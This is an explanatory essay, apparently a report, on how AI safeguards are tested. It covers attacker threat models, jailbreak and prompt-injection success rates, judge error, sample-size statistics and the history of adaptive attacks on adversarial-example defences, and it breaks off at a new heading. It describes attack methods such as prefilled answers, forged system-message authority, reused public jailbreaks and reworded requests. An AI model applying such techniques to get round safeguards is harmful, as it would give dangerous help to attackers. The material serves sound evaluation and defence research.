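# Testing AI Safeguards Against Attackers of Increasing Skill and Resources

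## What a test of AI safeguards measures

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or obeying a hostile instruction. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and they filter the models' inputs and outputs. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, also counts measures that keep dangerous users from getting access, and maintenance that keeps the other safeguards working as new attacks appear.

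Testers find out whether safeguards work by attacking them, which is usually called red-teaming. They collect requests that the system should refuse, try to get it to comply anyway, and report how often they succeeded. The result is often a single percentage, which depends heavily on who the attackers were. An amateur and a funded team of specialists will get different results from the same system.

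Tests of AI safeguards mainly cover two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the first, the user is the attacker and searches for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its developer forbids, such as help with a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an outsider who plants an instruction in a web page or a message. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its user's behalf by reading email, browsing or running software, comes across the instruction and follows it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks mostly concern content that endangers the public, while prompt injections hurt particular users, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

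### One evaluation, step by step

In June and July 2026, for example, the research organisation FAR.AI tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI by attacking them in five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each domain. Half were technical requests whose content leaves little room for an innocent reading, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were simpler and openly harmful. A badly chosen request undermines the rest of the test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts in the political category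 clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was supposed to break.

Models refuse almost all of these requests when a user makes them plainly. Timm and colleagues therefore combined the requests with attacks built from 67 components, such as role-play framings, false claims of authority, encodings of the text and scripted follow-up questions. Most of the components came from published papers, code repositories and online communities. They can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together by hand.

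The testers sent the attacks through each provider's ordinary API and recorded the answers. They first tried the attacks on a few goals, then ran only those that passed on the full set. They ran most of the models at a high reasoning level throughout, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak.

A language model graded each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack had to pass all three scales to count as a success. The automated grading agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

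Errors like these move the final figure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a single attempt per goal. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it mistakes for successes, then

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

With the FAR.AI error rates, a true rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%, so the system would look safer than it is. The bias can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

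An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which an attack succeeds. These two rates can differ widely. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that published rates usually count goals, and some studies count a goal as met if any one of many attempts worked. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison in which researchers sampled 392 answers per goal for their own method and one for a rival method.

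Timm and colleagues computed the share of goals that each attack achieved within each domain to find universal jailbreaks, which are reusable jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Studies set different thresholds for "most"; this one required more than 75% of the goals in at least one of the five domains. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 that the red-teamer assembled, 385 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None from either set was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

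For Grok 4.5, the share of attacks that counted as universal rose from about 6% to 77% when someone with experience chose from the same stock of building blocks. The model, the goals and the judges also stayed the same.

### Where the attacker enters

The attacker affects the test mainly at the second step, through the choice of attacks, and again at the last, through the number of tries. A threat model is a full description of the attacker, covering who they are, what they want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. Chouldechova and colleagues formalize it as (s, D, C), where s is the standard for success, D is the range of harmful goals of interest, and C is the set of conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. They find that such probabilistic threat models have long been influential in machine-learning security but remain largely absent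 from AI red-teaming.

C includes the attacker's access to the system and the attack budget, which is the attempts, hours, computing power or money the attacker may spend. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see only its probability scores, and those who see only the text it returns. Systems connected to other software allow more kinds of access. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) contrasts a user who can only submit prompts with attackers who can upload documents, control a web page or fine-tune part of the model, and warns that comparisons between defences mislead when studies don't specify the attacker's access.

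What a test measures also depends on whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence. All 1,500 FAR.AI combinations were static, including the expert's; the team put off adaptive methods because searching against a live model costs much more. Machine learning researchers have long drawn this distinction. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them at success rates above 90%.

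Evaluators often don't fully report attackers' skill and resources. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. Requirements for the attackers' expertise ranged from none stated to licensed professionals, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The appendix sorts only 15 of the 38 human exercises by expertise and 9 by duration without explaining the gaps, so some may come from how the reviewers sorted the exercises. But *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) had already reported that no standard existed for disclosing such details, and that teams of subject-matter experts, who seemed to get more time and computing power than others, did not publish how much they used. For automated attacks, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety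 Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that most papers report results at one chosen budget, typically the one that gives the highest success rate for the resources at hand, without showing how the rate changes with the budget.

Naming the attacker may not be enough to establish what a test measures. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks with a single attacking model and varied only its instructions. The length of the instructions, and whether they included examples, predicted how often the attacks succeeded. Tests with human attackers have more variables to control. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists expertise, mood and teamwork among the factors that make results hard to compare. It cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect the outcome than access to a language model.

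A safeguard evaluation can state which attacker it assumes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds its structured argument that a system is safe enough around a "novice actor", an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. It defines a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of effort toward large-scale harm. Because the paper gives these numbers, readers can dispute them.

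### What a success proves and what a failure does not

A system is robust against attackers with a given budget if no attack they could carry out works, or at least if none works more often than some tolerated rate. A test tries only a handful of these attacks. If one works, and a check of the response rules out a grading error, the claim of robustness is false. If none works, the claim may still be false, because an attack that nobody tried might have worked.

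In FAR.AI's tests, 1,000 random draws from a space of 100 million combinations produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. By the usual rule of thumb for samples with no hits (three divided by the sample size), the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300,000 working combinations, assuming the draw was roughly even. This estimate covers only combinations of 67 known building blocks. The expert's 500 failures are better evidence, but they cover only one expert using static attacks. Timm and colleagues caution that finding no universal jailbreak does not guarantee security.

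Standard test sets omit whole classes of attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorted the attacks described in 932 papers into a matrix of types and found that three major benchmarks together cover at most 25% of the matrix.

Error bars on an attack's success rate don't account for better attackers. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 goals give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 58%. This interval describes how the result might vary if the same attack were tried on more goals of the same kind. A better attacker's success rate may be well outside it.

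Failed attacks can still provide useful evidence about a safeguard. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that the filter works against that attacker and others like it, but it doesn't show whether the filter would stop a person who tried a different approach. Results from other systems are a reason for caution. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of official testing, in which every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

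### The proposal

If a success rate describes a system and an attacker together, an evaluation should vary the attacker. Under the proposal, evaluators define several levels of attacker by skill, knowledge, access and resources, test the system at every level, and publish a separate success rate for each. In the notation above, they hold the success standard s and the goals D fixed and change only the conditions C.

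Take an invented chatbot that faces 200 harmful goals. All the attackers and figures in this table are made up.

| Attacker (invented) | Skill and budget | Share of the 200 goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Copies public jailbreaks; one hour | 2% |
| Persistent amateur | Modifies public jailbreaks; one week | 9% |
| Skilled individual | Experienced, with automated tools; one month and $5,000 | 46% |
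| Funded team | Specialists who know how the safeguards work; six months | 91% |

A developer who tested only with the novice could truthfully report 2%, while a critic who hired the team could just as truthfully report 91%. The average of the four, 37%, does not match any single attacker's result. Readers need the first row if they are worried about impulsive misuse and the last if they are worried about a well-funded group.

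Graded results show how a safeguard performs against weaker attackers as well as the strongest. Nasr and colleagues hold that the metric that matters is how a defence stands up to the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. They want to know whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. Reporting only that result is a sensible way to expose weak defences, but it leaves out the value of a safeguard that stops nearly everyone except specialists. Delay is also valuable, and the AI Security Institute describes combining test results into an estimate of how much safeguards slow down bad actors.

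The format has at least one precedent in AI governance. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates a range of governance mechanisms against adversaries of low, medium and high capability. It rates one mechanism as adequate against low-capability users, partial against medium-capability users and inadequate against high-capability users. These ratings come from written analysis, whereas the proposal calls for measurements.

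Testing by level still leaves attacks untried, because each level contains far more attacks than anyone can run. Apart from sampling and grading errors, every figure in the table is therefore a minimum. The novice achieved 2% of the goals, but a luckier or more inventive novice might have achieved more. Comparing levels also provides a check on the testers. If each attacker can do everything the one above it in the table can do, the true success rate cannot fall from one row to the next. If the measured rate falls by more than chance would explain, whoever played the stronger attacker probably did not make full use of that attacker's skill and resources.

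## How crude attacks make safeguards look stronger than they are

The least capable attacker an evaluator can use is someone who types a harmful request in plain words and gives up when the model refuses. Many widely used safety tests use this attacker or one only slightly more capable. Current models do well on these tests, including some models whose safeguards a beginner could get past in an afternoon.

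### Two models that refused almost everything

In November 2026 FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that Kimi complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. They then tried a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. When they used the same short opening every time, Kimi gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the attack worked in every threat domain they tested.

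A language model writes by continuing the existing text, so an answer that opens with agreement is likely to continue agreeing. Kimi may have learned to start its answer with a refusal when a request looks harmful, which is a narrower skill than declining to produce the harmful content at any point in the answer. Testers can't distinguish the two skills using direct requests.

FAR.AI had found much the same in May with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used DeepSeek's official API to send the model requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model blocked every request when they asked directly. They then tried three attacks that need no machine-learning expertise.

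| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success rate across domains | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | None | The user's message |
| Public jailbreak, reused unchanged | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Invented authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message (standing instructions to the model) |
| Prefilled answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both messages and the opening of the answer |

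The attack that required the fewest resources was also the most successful. Someone had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. Jailbreaking the model barely reduced its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

A much broader measurement shows a smaller drop. The industry consortium MLCommons defines a "Resilience Gap":

Resilience Gap = safety score on plain requests − safety score under attack.

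MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes version 0.5 of the standard, which scores models' answers to requests from existing safety benchmarks before and after applying a standard suite of common jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, misdirection and encoding. Across 39 text models, the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points with the jailbreaks, and 35 of the models received a lower safety grade. Across five systems that accept images as well as text, the average score fell by 25.27 points.

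MLCommons uses the same automated judge for both conditions, which matters because the choice of judge can change the measured success rate. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and at first found that attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers replaced their rule-based judge with one that assessed the content of the answers, the rates became 17.2% and 18.4%, so nearly all of the apparent difference between the two models had come from the rule-based judge.

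A small gap can mean that the model is robust, that the attacks were weak, or that the model did so badly on plain requests that its score had little room to fall. MLCommons averages over many systems, while FAR.AI reports each attack separately, so an average gap of 20 points is compatible with a model failing almost completely under one attack. Such a failure matters because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

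### Requests that announce their malice

Test sets for refusal often contain requests that no careful criminal would write. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) studied two of the most influential, AdvBench and HarmBench. Together with the main test sets derived from them, they are cited in more than 5,700 papers. The study found that the requests rely heavily on openly incriminating phrases, such as a wish to avoid getting caught, so a model could pass by learning to react to those phrases.

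To test this, they had a language model remove the incriminating language from each request while keeping the harmful aim and the relevant details. They sent both versions to ten models and counted the share of requests that got a harmful answer. For a rewritten request, the answer also had to be practical enough to use in the real world. When an attempt failed, they gave the rewriting model the failed versions and had it try again.

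| Test set | Original requests | First rewrite | After the last rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (207 requests) | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% (third) |
| HarmBench (200 requests) | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% (fifth) |
| StrongREJECT (288 requests) | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% (fourth) |

The figures are averages over the ten models. For StrongREJECT, the researchers had to replace one of the models with a newer version. GPT-4o complied with none of the original AdvBench requests, but with 81% of them after one rewrite.

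Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse largely because of incriminating language. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the rewriting also moved requests out of the real world, for example into a game. Fictional framing is itself a familiar jailbreak technique, and they did not measure the two changes separately. The same model, GPT-5.1, also rewrote the requests and judged the answers. The safer conclusion is that an easy change of wording and setting removes most of the refusals seen on these test sets.

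*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) provides cleaner evidence about wording from a different kind of safeguard, models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. The researchers gave these models harmless tasks. Refusals rose sharply when the researchers inserted words typical of attacks, but not when they inserted comparable neutral words. The models also refused far more often when a harmless task came at the end of the input. Since the tasks contained no attack, the models must have been reacting to vocabulary and position.

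Repeated requests make the problem worse. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests have a near-identical counterpart in the set. They cut the set to 207 requests before running their own experiment. A model that has learned to refuse one of these requests is credited again for refusing each near-copy.

### Attacks the developer already knows

Once an attack is public, developers can collect examples of it and train the model to refuse them. The model may then refuse prompts in that format but remain just as likely to comply with the same request in another format.

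*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports campaigns of 50,000 attempts that obfuscated harmful requests, for example by encoding the text. At most 0.2% succeeded. The attacks that still worked changed the framing of a request, meaning its context and the apparent reason for asking, and an adaptive search did better than any fixed attack. An evaluator who ran only the obfuscation campaign would have seen a nearly perfect score on a very large sample, but learned almost nothing about how well the safeguards handle changes in framing.

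Obfuscation still works on other models. In *Systematic Evaluation*, it succeeded at least some of the time on all seven models tested, including four that gave no harmful answers to direct requests. An attack that no longer works on one developer's models can therefore still work on another's, so evaluators can't assume that every well-known attack is weak.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrates the risk of relying on a list of published attacks. The cloud company Ubicloud gave it 93.5 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance, using two attack methods from the research literature. FAR.AI bypassed its safeguards every time with a jailbreak from social media. The two tests used different requests and graders, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a buyer who saw only Ubicloud's score would have had little reason to expect FAR.AI's result.

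### One technique at a time, and one try per goal

Testers often apply techniques separately, with one batch of requests in code and another inside a role-play. A model may learn to recognise each technique alone but miss a combination. The prefill attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro combined two techniques, a forged assessment that the request was safe and the beginning of a compliant answer. Testing techniques one at a time also leaves out nearly all the attacks that an attacker could build by combining parts from a collection like the one in FAR.AI's leaderboard study.

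The benefit of combining techniques is harder to determine, because neither FAR.AI's DeepSeek test nor the intent-laundering experiment separates the contribution of each part. A badly chosen mixture may work worse than a good single technique. MLCommons found that the same tactic's effect varied widely between systems, so even the choice of a single technique can favour one system over another.

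Testing each goal with only one attempt hides two weaknesses. A model that refuses a request once may, by chance, comply when the same request is repeated. It may also comply when an attacker responds to its refusal or builds up to the request over several messages, which a single-message test doesn't measure.

Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compared attacks that used one message with attacks that used several. The two success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco, which sells AI security products, concludes that single-message tests are no substitute for tests with several messages. Because the difference can go in either direction, a simple correction, such as adding a fixed margin to every single-message score, would not work.

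Attackers can also split a task into pieces that each look harmless. A safeguard trained to check one message at a time then won't detect anything to refuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how graders at Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming, score the whole conversation instead. If three partial answers add up to a working tool, the graders count the model as having supplied it.

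However, their published comparison can't detect this because all 1,849 prompts are single messages. On those, the leading open-weight model gave a harmful and usable answer 44% of the time. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Differences that large are probably real for single requests, but Cisco's results suggest the order could change once attackers can send follow-up messages.

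### What a clean result can show

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much it should change a reader's mind when a model passes a test without giving a single harmful answer.

The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model is risky and gives a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts. Under the second, it is acceptable and does so at half that rate, 0.5%. If the prompts are independent, the probability of n clean answers in a row is 0.99^n for the risky model and 0.995^n for the acceptable one. The ratio of the two,

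Λ = (0.99 / 0.995)^n,

is the factor by which a clean result changes the odds that the model is the risky one. To halve those odds, Λ must be at most 1/2, which requires

n ≥ ln 2 / ln(0.995 / 0.99) = 0.6931 / 0.005038 ≈ 137.6.

So 138 clean trials are enough. The risky model would pass such a test about 25% of the time and the acceptable model about 50% of the time. A reader who started with even odds would now put the probability that the model is risky at one in three. That is evidence that the model is acceptable, but most people would want more before relying on it.

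For small rates, the required number is approximately ln 2 / (p(1 − r)), where p is the risky rate and r is the acceptable rate divided by the risky one. A harm ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many trials. Kaur gives these sample sizes, with r fixed at one half:

| What a clean result should achieve | Risky rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
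| Keep the risky model's chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. These sets can be useful for detecting harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but they quickly become too small for rarer harms. For example, a model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench.

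The figure of 138 depends on several assumptions. The result is relative to the two chosen rates, so it can't show that the true rate is zero or that it is 0.5%. The rates also depend on which answers the judge counts as harmful. If the judge misses a quarter of the harmful answers and makes no other mistakes, the requirement rises from 138 to 184.

Test sets most obviously break the assumption that prompts are independent. When prompts come in families of m similar items, with a correlation ρ between answers within a family, statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts. Families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 1.9, so the evaluator would need about 262 prompts to get the information of 138 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but it is clear enough that near-copies like those in AdvBench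 increase the number of prompts needed.

Larger samples don't help with kinds of attack that the sample leaves out, because a different attack procedure has its own harm rate, and the old sample may provide no information about it. Kaur gives the example of a model that is harmful only on a certain class of inputs. If that class is common in use but almost absent from the test, the test can find no harm however often the model does harm in practice. Any conclusion about use needs a further assumption about how the test inputs relate to the inputs in use.

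DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a 100% harm rate under a public jailbreak. An evaluator who sent it only direct requests could have seen 138 refusals in 138 attempts and correctly halved the odds of a 1% harm rate on direct requests.

Kaur's more general formula shows that refusals count in a model's favour only if a model that is easy to jailbreak would be less likely to refuse. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial elicits harmful output from a model that is easy to jailbreak, and q₀ the same probability for a model that is hard to jailbreak. A clean run of n trials multiplies the odds that the model is easy to jailbreak by ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n. If both kinds of model refuse every direct request, both probabilities are zero and the factor is 1 for any n, so the refusals give the evaluator no evidence about which kind of model is being tested.

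A skilled attacker can supply more evidence with far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. The same reduction would take about 440 clean prompts at the 1% and 0.5% rates. The campaign counts as one trial no matter how many messages it contains, because each message depends on the ones before. Its failure is strong evidence because the two rates are far apart, and would be much weaker evidence if the campaign broke 85% of acceptable models. Evaluators can estimate the first rate by running the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the result.

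### The test or the claim

Direct requests are still a reasonable test of how a model treats people who ask directly. Some users are careless, impulsive or curious, and many of them won't look for a jailbreak. For a developer who wants to know how the model responds to those users, the relevant number is Kimi's 0.3%, not the 99.4%.

Simple tests are also easy to repeat, so developers can run them on every version of a model to detect lost robustness. In *A Red-Team Study*, the attack that used the fewest resources rephrased each request once to make it more persuasive. It succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against the next point release, where its success rate was within a percentage point of that of a search using far more resources. The researchers consider the increase a real loss of robustness.

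Comparisons also need to test for excessive caution, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless request on a similar topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 14.09 out of 100 for risk, but its score of 21.8 for wrongly refusing harmless requests was the highest of the 26 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 for risk and 1.4 for wrongful refusal. Knight and colleagues warn that prompts chosen because they defeated certain models can be unfair to similar ones, so the team spread the development work roughly evenly over several companies' models.

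A version of FORTRESS is one of five components of the Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. The index scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Three other components also adapt public tests. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to check whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) calls this version of the index a starting point and describes plans to include more sophisticated techniques in future versions.

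That is a fair description of what the index can support. The same article also presents the evaluation as a simulation of how "a motivated actor" could engage with each model. That claim is harder to defend, because the FORTRESS experts developed their public prompts in March and April 2025, and a motivated attacker in December 2026 has newer material to copy. A high score on the index is good evidence that a model behaves sensibly with ordinary users and unsophisticated attackers, but it doesn't show how the model would do against someone with fifteen minutes and a jailbreak that the index doesn't contain.

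In cases like this, the fault lies mainly in the claim. Kaur takes this view of safety benchmarks in general, but objects to calling them worthless because they support some statements well. Kaur argues that laboratories should publish the statement that the design supports along with the result. For Kimi, a sound statement would be "Users who asked directly got harmful help 0.3% of the time." Even a million direct requests would not support the claim that "the safeguards prevent biological misuse."

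Other faults are in the test itself, and describing the results more modestly won't fix them. Near-identical prompts and unreliable judges distort the measured result, sometimes making the model look worse than it is. FAR.AI built *ClearHarm*, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, after finding that many existing benchmarks include questions that some developers' rules allow a model to answer, such as requests for medical advice. A model loses points on those benchmarks for answering such questions as its developer intended.

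## Attacks designed against a known defence

Researchers in machine-learning security learned to distrust fixed attacks several years before chatbots became popular. They were working on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "truck" or "dog". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool the classifier. A person still sees a truck, but the classifier labels the picture differently.

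Attackers find these alterations by calculation. A classifier computes a score for each category, and the gradient of a score gives the direction in which to change every pixel to raise that score fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. One common version searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where x is the original image. The first term measures the size of the alteration, ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to the wrong answer the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two.

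### From ten detectors to thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all. They tried attackers who didn't know a detector was present, attackers who knew how it had been trained but had no copy, and attackers who knew everything about it. Six detectors did much worse than their makers believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them. Against fully informed attackers, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

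One team trained a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra category for adversarial examples. The classifier caught 98.5% of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner built against the unprotected classifier. When they then used the same algorithm against the protected classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the alterations were only about 10% larger on average.

Another detector was a separate network, so the attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function. Suppose the classifier gives scores Z_F(x)₁ to Z_F(x)_N for N ordinary categories, and the detector gives a score Z_D(x) that is positive when it flags an attack. They defined

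G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the ordinary categories, and

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) × maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for one extra category.

As long as the top ordinary score is positive, the extra category has the highest score whenever the detector flags the image, and an ordinary category does otherwise. An attack that makes G output a wrong ordinary category has therefore fooled both networks. This attack also worked every time. Carlini and Wagner report that the most obvious choice of function often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

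A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference, all of which were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which stopped the standard attacks from finding adversarial examples but didn't remove the examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

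One of the six defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The paper that proposed it reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and ruled out a stronger one, covering many more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the two defences that didn't rely on useless gradients. Both used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples. The stronger one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. That is far from secure, but it shows that a defence can pass an adaptive test of a modest and precise claim.

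In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into guidelines, without testing any defences themselves. They advised authors to state a threat model, attack their own defence as hard as they could and release their code. They considered tests that ignore the defence's design to be of very limited use.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all 13. Many of the researchers who proposed these defences had tested them with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those originally tried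 and needed only well-known tools.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But they chose them before knowing the outcomes and reported every case. In 2017, the problem was that authors skipped the adaptive attack. By 2020, most ran one, but not well enough to find their defence's weakness.

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys a neighbouring field in which defenders use adversarial attacks. Owners of pictures alter them so that unwanted AI systems fail to process them. The survey finds that researchers still validate most of these protections mainly against static or weakly adaptive opponents.

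### How an adaptive evaluation works

The tester assumes that the attacker knows the defence, then reads the design, works out which part stops existing attacks, and looks for a way round it. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defences often depend on only one or two components, so an attack on those components can be simpler and stronger than an attack on the whole defence.

The tester then needs an objective, a number for the search to improve. It has to cover the whole defended system, as Carlini and Wagner's merged function did, and rise only when the attack gets stronger. Tramèr and colleagues found several evaluations in which even a perfect search could have failed, because the best possible score did not correspond to a successful attack.

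Nasr and colleagues describe the search for attacks on language models as a feedback loop with four steps: propose candidate attacks, score the system's responses, select the promising candidates, and update the method for proposing new ones. Against an image classifier, the attacker can mostly use the gradient to improve candidates. Text is harder to adjust in small steps, so the proposals usually come from a person or another language model.

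If the search fails, the tester should suspect the search before crediting the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks:

- Doubling the number of search steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- Allowing larger alterations should raise the success rate, and with no limit on the alteration every attack should eventually succeed.
- An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one with less.
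- The attack should work on an undefended copy of the system and on defences that others have already broken.

The third check would have exposed one of the nine defences from 2018, which encoded pixel values in coarse steps. In the original evaluation, the classifier was right on 80% of images under a full-access attack, but on only 67% under adversarial examples built against a different model, an attack that needs much less access. Athalye and colleagues repaired the full-access attack and reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

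Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is good. Carlini and colleagues warn that a worthless defence could probably satisfy the whole list.

### Why the tester assumes that the design is public

The assumption that attackers know the defence comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, an idea now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Modern cryptographers follow it by publishing the algorithm and keeping only the key secret.

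Carlini and colleagues allow a machine-learning defence to keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The defence may keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, but not a fixed random number it adds to every output, because an attacker can find that number by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

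Developers of AI systems rarely publish their safeguards in detail, so real attackers often don't know how they work. This secrecy gives some protection, which testers can measure, but it may not stop most attacks. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instruction for them probably came from the material it read. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on one model, they succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of MELON's design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

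Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. This position is right for anyone claiming that a defence is robust, but too strict for a developer who only wants to know what an attacker would achieve with a copied jailbreak.

### Twelve defences for language models

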